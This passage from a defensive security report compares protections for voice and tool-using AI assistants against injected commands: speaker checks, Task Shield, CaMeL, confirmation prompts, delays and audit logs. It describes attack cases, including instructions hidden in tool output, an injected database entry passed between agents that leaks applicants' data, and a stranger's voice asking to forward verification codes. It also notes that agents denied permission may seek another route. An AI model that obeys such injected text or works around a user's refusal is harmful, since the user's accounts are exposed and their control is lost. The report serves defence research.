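The remaining defence is a liveness check, which looks for physical evidence that a person is producing the sound at that moment. In principle this works against both recordings and clones, however good they are. But a stranger in the room would also pass, so the system must also check whose voice it is. VAuth does both at once, because the vibrations have to come from the person wearing the sensor. Its results against replay are encouraging, but they come from a 2017 prototype tested on 18 people.

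Wang and colleagues note that methods for protecting voice identity can require enrolment, special hardware or assumptions about how the sound reaches the device. Their survey compares the methods' strengths and limits but gives no error rates, so it doesn't show how well liveness checks detect today's voice clones. A strict check would also lock out people who speak through a synthetic voice, a problem Esposito raised about blocking loudspeakers.

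A spoken code is a simpler addition. Tom's Guide's *How Alexa+ accidentally ruined my kid’s birthday* recommends turning on the four-digit code that Alexa+ can require before placing an order. Even an attacker with a perfect clone of the owner's voice would need the code. But the owner has to say it aloud, and an attacker close enough to inject a command is usually close enough to hear it.

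## Checking each action against the user's request: Task Shield and CaMeL

An assistant that can't identify the speaker can still check whether its next action fits the user's request. If the user only asked for the weather, a tool call that sends a text message is suspicious, however genuine the voice sounded. Task Shield and CaMeL, two defences designed for assistants that read text, use this idea. In tests, they stop nearly all injected instructions. Nobody seems to have tested either on speech, where the attacker's words can become part of the user's request.

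### Task Shield

An injected instruction can be unwanted without being harmful. *The Task Shield* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who wants the steps for one pasta dish from a menu. The menu's footer contains an instruction to describe every dish and its cost. A filter for dangerous content wouldn't flag it, even though the user didn't ask for those descriptions.

Task Shield therefore checks whether each instruction helps with something the user requested. It works in three steps, and a language model does the reading and scoring:

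1. It extracts every instruction from each new message, including implied ones. If the message came from the user, its instructions go onto a list of the user's tasks.
2. It compares every other instruction, including the assistant's own plans and tool calls, with each task on the list. Each comparison gives a score from 0 (no help) to 1.
3. It adds up the scores. If the total is zero or close to it, Task Shield blocks the tool call and reminds the assistant what the user wanted.

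For an instruction e and a list of user tasks T, the total is

C(e) = Σ c(e, t), summed over every task t in T

Scores work better here than a plain yes or no because useful steps can be indirect. For example, the assistant has to look up which meeting rooms are free before it can book one.

Jia and colleagues tested Task Shield on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant works with simulated email, calendar, banking, travel and Slack tools while attackers hide instructions in what the tools return. The most effective attack succeeded against GPT-4o in 47.69% of cases without a defence and 2.07% with Task Shield. During attacks, the assistant completed 69.79% of its users' tasks with Task Shield and 50.08% without a defence. Another defence, repeating the user's request after the untrusted text, still let 27.82% of attacks through.

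Task Shield did worst on banking tasks, where 6.25% of attacks still worked. The researchers ran each task once, on one benchmark, with models from one company. They also warn that an attacker could write text to mislead the scoring model.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, depends less on a model's judgement. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that it builds on a design with two language models that Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model reads the user's request and plans the work, but never sees emails, web pages or other outside material. A quarantined model reads that material but has no tools.

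Suppose a user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind Bob about tomorrow's meeting. Before anything opens the email, the privileged model writes a short, complete program that fetches the email, has the quarantined model extract an address, and sends the reminder there. If the email contains an instruction to delete the user's calendar, the instruction has no effect because the program has no step that deletes anything.

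The attacker could still trick the quarantined model into returning the wrong address. CaMeL therefore labels every value in the program. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the labels record where the value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, ordinary software checks the labels against a set of rules. Here the address came from an email, so a rule might allow the reminder only if the address is already a trusted contact or the user approves it when the assistant asks.

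Outside material can still influence which planned steps the program takes. If the plan is to phone the office when an email is urgent, an attacker can make the email look urgent. But the attacker can't add a step to the plan.

Planning without seeing the material makes some tasks harder. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL completes 67% of AgentDojo tasks under its strict rules. Somebody also has to write the rules, and *No More, No Less* (2026) argues that this is infeasible for long, exploratory computer tasks, where the necessary steps emerge along the way. This is less of a problem for most voice requests, which are short and predictable.

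### Successors in 2026

CaMeL protects a single agent, but many products divide the work between several. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, asked a system of three agents, all using CaMeL, to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent queried the database, a second coordinated the work, and a third sent messages. The first two treated an instruction hidden in the database as data, without following it. But the coordinator included it in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

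The researchers call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction when it crosses from one agent to the next. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and software keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instruction channel.

On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average across five models without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without either defense, so the benchmark may now be too easy for the strongest models. On a separate set of professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average.

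*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the approach to agents that operate a computer through its screen, which is also how the Doubao phone assistant works. Because the plan is fixed, content on the screen can't add new steps, but an attacker may still be able to change the data that the steps use.

A check closer to Task Shield is already in wide use. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" with a classifier that examines each tool call and blocks risky ones, partly by checking whether they match what the user wanted. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that an outside company tried 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But without auto mode, the same models let through only 0.09% of attacks, so this test doesn't show how much protection the check adds.

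### When the attacker's words become part of the request

All these defences start from a request that they assume is the user's. In AgentDojo that is true by construction, because the user's words and the attacker's arrive separately. It is also largely true of a notification, since the phone's software knows that the text came from a messaging app. If the owner had asked CaMeL to read out notifications, the plan would have had no step for opening a window. (The misread "yes" would still be a danger if the planner used it without a reliable record of the question.)

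CaMeL should also be able to handle AudioHijack's recordings when the user uploads them as files. It could give the file to a quarantined model, which could be hijacked but would have no tools to misuse. Nobody seems to have tried this.

Task Shield and CaMeL, working as designed, would let through a command from a second voice in the microphone if the assistant mistook that voice for the user's. Task Shield's published algorithm adds every instruction in a user's message to its list of the user's tasks without checking any of them, so the list would include the attacker's instruction. CaMeL's privileged model would likewise write a plan that includes the attacker's action.

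In the permission formula from Wang and colleagues, a = P(s, d, u, c), the error enters through the speaker, s. If the assistant mistakes a stranger's command for the owner's, it grants a permission the stranger should not have, even if the permission rules, P, are sound and the assistant is right about the action and the context. Task Shield and CaMeL improve P, but they rely on something else to identify the speaker.

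Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an assistant mistakes the attacker's words for the user's in 30% of attacks, and that Task Shield lets through all of those and 2.07% of the rest. The attacker would succeed about 31% of the time. Improving Task Shield to block all the rest would reduce this only to 30%, whereas reducing the misattributions to 10% would bring it down to about 12%.

Peters-Gill and colleagues describe much the same failure, boundary laundering, in which a coordinating agent in their system turned a database entry into an instruction. Similarly, the component of a voice assistant that interprets sound can treat a stranger's speech as the user's request. Their remedy suggests putting the user's speech in the instruction channel and all other speech in the data channel.

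Multi-CaMeL's software runs the tools itself, so it can identify with certainty which values came from them. A voice assistant has to estimate who spoke, using speaker checks that make mistakes, so CaMeL's guarantee would hold only when the estimate was right. Wang and colleagues note that the controls agents use when they act rarely take into account who spoke or to whom.

### A calendar request and a second voice

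Suppose a user asks an assistant to add a meeting with Anna to the calendar for Tuesday at three. At the same time, another voice asks it to forward verification texts to a phone number. Banks and other services send short codes in these texts to confirm a login, so whoever receives them may be able to get into the user's accounts.

If the assistant keeps the voices apart, Task Shield's list has one item, the meeting. Forwarding texts contributes nothing to the meeting, so the call scores 0 and Task Shield blocks it. If the assistant merges the voices, the list also includes the attacker's instruction to forward texts. The call scores 1 for that item, which brings its total to 1, enough to pass.

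Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions it needs. Wang and colleagues describe MiniScope, which works out the permissions the current task requires, and SEAgent, which enforces rules about which tools may use which information. A system like MiniScope would grant access to the calendar for the meeting. If forwarding texts appeared to be part of the task, it would grant access to the texts too.

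The table compares the defences in both cases. It is reasoning from how they work, not the result of a test.

| Defence | The assistant keeps the voices apart | The assistant merges them |
|---|---|---|
| Task Shield | Blocks the forwarding | Allows it |
| CaMeL's plan | Contains only the calendar entry | Contains the forwarding too |
| CaMeL's rules on data | Have nothing to stop | Can block it, if they protect verification texts whoever asks |
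| Permissions chosen for each task | Cover only the calendar | Cover the calendar and the texts |
| Permissions fixed in advance | Block it if the assistant may never forward texts | Block it in the same way |
| Confirmation | Unnecessary | Can stop it, if the user understands the question and the attacker can't answer |

Defences that check actions against the user's request fail once that request includes the attacker's words. A fixed rule about verification texts still works because it doesn't depend on who seems to be asking. CaMeL can enforce such a rule through its labels, for example by letting only the phone's owner read these texts. But the rule has to ignore where the recipient's number came from. The attacker spoke the number aloud, so CaMeL labels it as the user's in the merged request, and a rule that trusts any number the user gives would accept it.

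Fixed rules also block some genuine requests. A couple who share a streaming account, for example, may sometimes want an assistant to forward a code from one to the other. They could do it by hand, which seems a small inconvenience for closing such a dangerous route. A ban on sending any messages at all would be much harder to justify.

Confirmation also helps because it gives the assistant new evidence. The user knows whether they asked for texts to be forwarded, even if they didn't notice the injected command.

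### What the question should contain

A confirmation gives the user a chance to catch the attack only if it describes the action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) criticises prompts such as "Allow this action?" that give no context. In the calendar example, a user who heard that question would assume it was about the meeting.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends describing the action and its recipient in plain language, and pausing if the user doesn't respond. This advice is untested, but both points apply to the attacks in this report. A question that names "verification texts" and an unfamiliar number is hard to mistake for one about a meeting. Pausing keeps the assistant from taking silence as consent and carrying out an injected command when the user hasn't heard the question.

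The assistant should also ask about the two actions separately. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* describes products that reduce interruptions by asking the user to approve a whole plan at once. Here the plan would contain both the meeting and the forwarding, so a user listening for the meeting might approve both with one "yes".

After the user answers, software has to make sure that the approved action is the one that runs. Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, do this with a procedure that they call preview and commit. A trusted component writes out the complete request ρ in a fixed form:

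ρ = (action, caller, session, inputs, context)

It then uses a secret key to compute a short code from ρ and attaches the approval to that code. Just before acting, a separate component computes the code again. If anyone has changed even one digit of the recipient's number, the codes differ and the action doesn't run. Each approval also expires and is valid only once. If SecureClaw refuses a request, it can suggest a safer alternative, such as saving a draft.

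With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, SecureClaw cut the attack success rate from 31.48% to 0.64%. The share of tasks that the assistant completed when there was no attack also fell, from 70.10% to 60.82%. In a voice assistant, a "yes" to the meeting could not authorise the forwarding, because the two requests would have different codes. But the "caller" in ρ would be whoever the phone identified as the speaker, so SecureClaw can show that the approved action ran, but not that the right person asked for it or approved it.

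A refusal should also cover the goal, not just one way of achieving it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that agents are designed to look for another way when a user denies permission. An assistant that isn't allowed to forward the codes by text might try to email them.

### Answering on a second channel

An attacker can supply a spoken "yes", as Esposito and colleagues did on the Echo. An answer on a screen is harder to fake from across the room, especially if the user must first unlock the phone with a fingerprint, face or passcode.

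ChatGPT's voice mode already requires users to approve some actions on the screen. There seems to be no published test of how often such a prompt stops an injected command, or of how many users approve an action without reading the prompt. Approval prompts should work well against an attacker who can only make sounds, because the attack would succeed only if the user approved the action by mistake.

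If a detector such as CADV had found a second voice, the on-screen prompt could also show a warning next to the request to forward texts. That would probably make people more careful, but nobody has tested this either. In a noisy office, the warning would appear so often that people would learn to ignore it.

### How people respond to repeated prompts

The best evidence on how people respond to repeated prompts comes from programmers. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approved 97% of its permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably safe, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness.

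Anthropic ran a more informative experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding task, each tester saw one prompt in which the experimenters had replaced the command with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic has an interest in this comparison because it was promoting auto mode. The testers also had less to lose than people working on their own projects, and they may have expected a test environment to be safe. Even so, 13.6% would need a very large upward correction to count as good protection. If voice users did no better, an attack that always worked without confirmation would still work about 86% of the time with confirmation.

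Smaller studies had similar results. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) surveyed 16 users of AI agents before an experiment. Only three said they read consent prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to get rid of the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt hadn't made clear what the command would do.

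Voice assistants may do better because most people make far fewer risky requests of them than a programmer makes of a coding agent, and so would see fewer prompts. A sentence about forwarding verification texts is also easier to understand than a line of code. But someone who is driving or cooking has less attention to spare than a tester at a desk.

Anthropic also found that users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, perhaps because people pay more attention to rarer and more meaningful questions. But people also reject plans because they want the work done differently, so the higher rejection rate isn't good evidence that they would notice an attack.

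It therefore makes sense to save confirmation for the actions that matter most. Tallam and Miller propose three levels of checking, though they didn't test them. The assistant would read open information after a basic check, ask a simple question before some changes to the user's own files, and require stronger approval for anything irreversible or visible to outsiders. Under this scheme, the meeting would need at most a simple question, and forwarding the texts would need the strongest approval.

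### The cost to people who rely on voice

Nobody seems to have measured how long confirmations delay hands-free users, or how many requests people abandon because of them. The burden must vary widely. Someone with wet hands can approve a message a minute later, but a driver may have to wait until the end of the journey. Some people use voice because they can't operate a screen at all, and a mandatory tap makes the action impossible for them.

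Spoken confirmation has its own drawbacks, because the assistant has to understand the answer. *Voice Agents* (2026) notes that speech recognition works less well for some groups of people, with documented differences between racial groups. These errors add up over a longer task. Suppose, for illustration, that an assistant understands 95% of one person's answers and 80% of another's. It would get through three confirmations in a row without a repeat about 86% of the time for the first person and 51% for the second, which could make it much more tedious for the second person to use.

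A fair design would probably let users choose their second channel in advance. One person might use a watch or a large physical button, and another might have a trusted relative approve money transfers. Someone who depends on a synthetic voice could connect it directly to the phone, so their answers wouldn't pass through the microphone. These options are also untested, and each would need secure setup.

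### Delay and undo

People who can't confirm an action beforehand may still be able to stop it if the assistant delays it. The assistant could hold an email in the outbox for a minute, or a purchase until the evening. It would tell the user what it was about to do and how to cancel it.

This requires the assistant to do more than go quiet when the user cancels. *Voice Agents* distinguishes stopping speech from cancelling an action the system has already prepared. A user who says "stop" when they hear about the forwarding expects it not to happen, but a badly designed assistant might stop talking and forward the texts anyway.

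Unless the system deliberately delays an action, the user has little time to object. *Voice Agents* includes results for DuplexSLA, a system that can produce tool calls during a conversation. It had a delay of 0.648 seconds and an accuracy of 85.56%, while a slower design took 2.77 seconds and reached 91.33%. Neither delay gives the user enough time to hear a sentence, understand it and respond.

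The right delay depends on the harm. Verification codes often expire within minutes, so delaying each forwarded text by 15 minutes would make most codes useless to an attacker, but also to a spouse who was meant to receive them. A delay of several hours might be reasonable for a bank transfer to a new recipient.

Undo works only when the harm is reversible. The user can delete a calendar entry or turn off a forwarding rule, but can't take back a code that an attacker has already seen. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts show whether the user can recover from an action, and that irreversible actions carry stronger warnings or need additional confirmation. Wang and colleagues also call for clear points where a system can still stop an unsafe action, and for ways to reverse or compensate for it afterwards. Neither source tests these proposals with voice users.

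### A log that the user can read

A log helps most with actions that continue unnoticed, such as a forwarding rule or a daily scheduled task. For each action, it should show the time, what the assistant did, any recipients, and whether the user can still undo it. Entries should describe the action in plain words, such as "started forwarding verification texts to a new number", instead of naming a software function.

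The software that runs the tools, not the model, should write the log, because that software can record each call it makes. *Voice Agents* warns that when the component that makes a decision also reports whether it succeeded, the report isn't independent evidence. A hijacked model might leave out the forwarding or describe it as part of the calendar task.

Wang and colleagues describe a system of this kind, Proof-of-Execution Memory. Its trusted action layer records completed operations in a tamper-evident ledger, which prevents false entries in the agent's memory from passing as evidence that an operation took place. They suggest that voice agents could use a similar record to work out what went wrong after an incident, but don't report testing this.

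Such a ledger would prove that the texts went to a certain number, but it might still name the phone's owner as the person who asked, because the assistant had attributed the stranger's words to the owner. To let the owner dispute the entry, the ledger would need to record how the assistant identified the speaker, with what confidence, and whether it detected other voices. A short recording would be better evidence, but it would also preserve the speech of guests and children who never agreed to be recorded.
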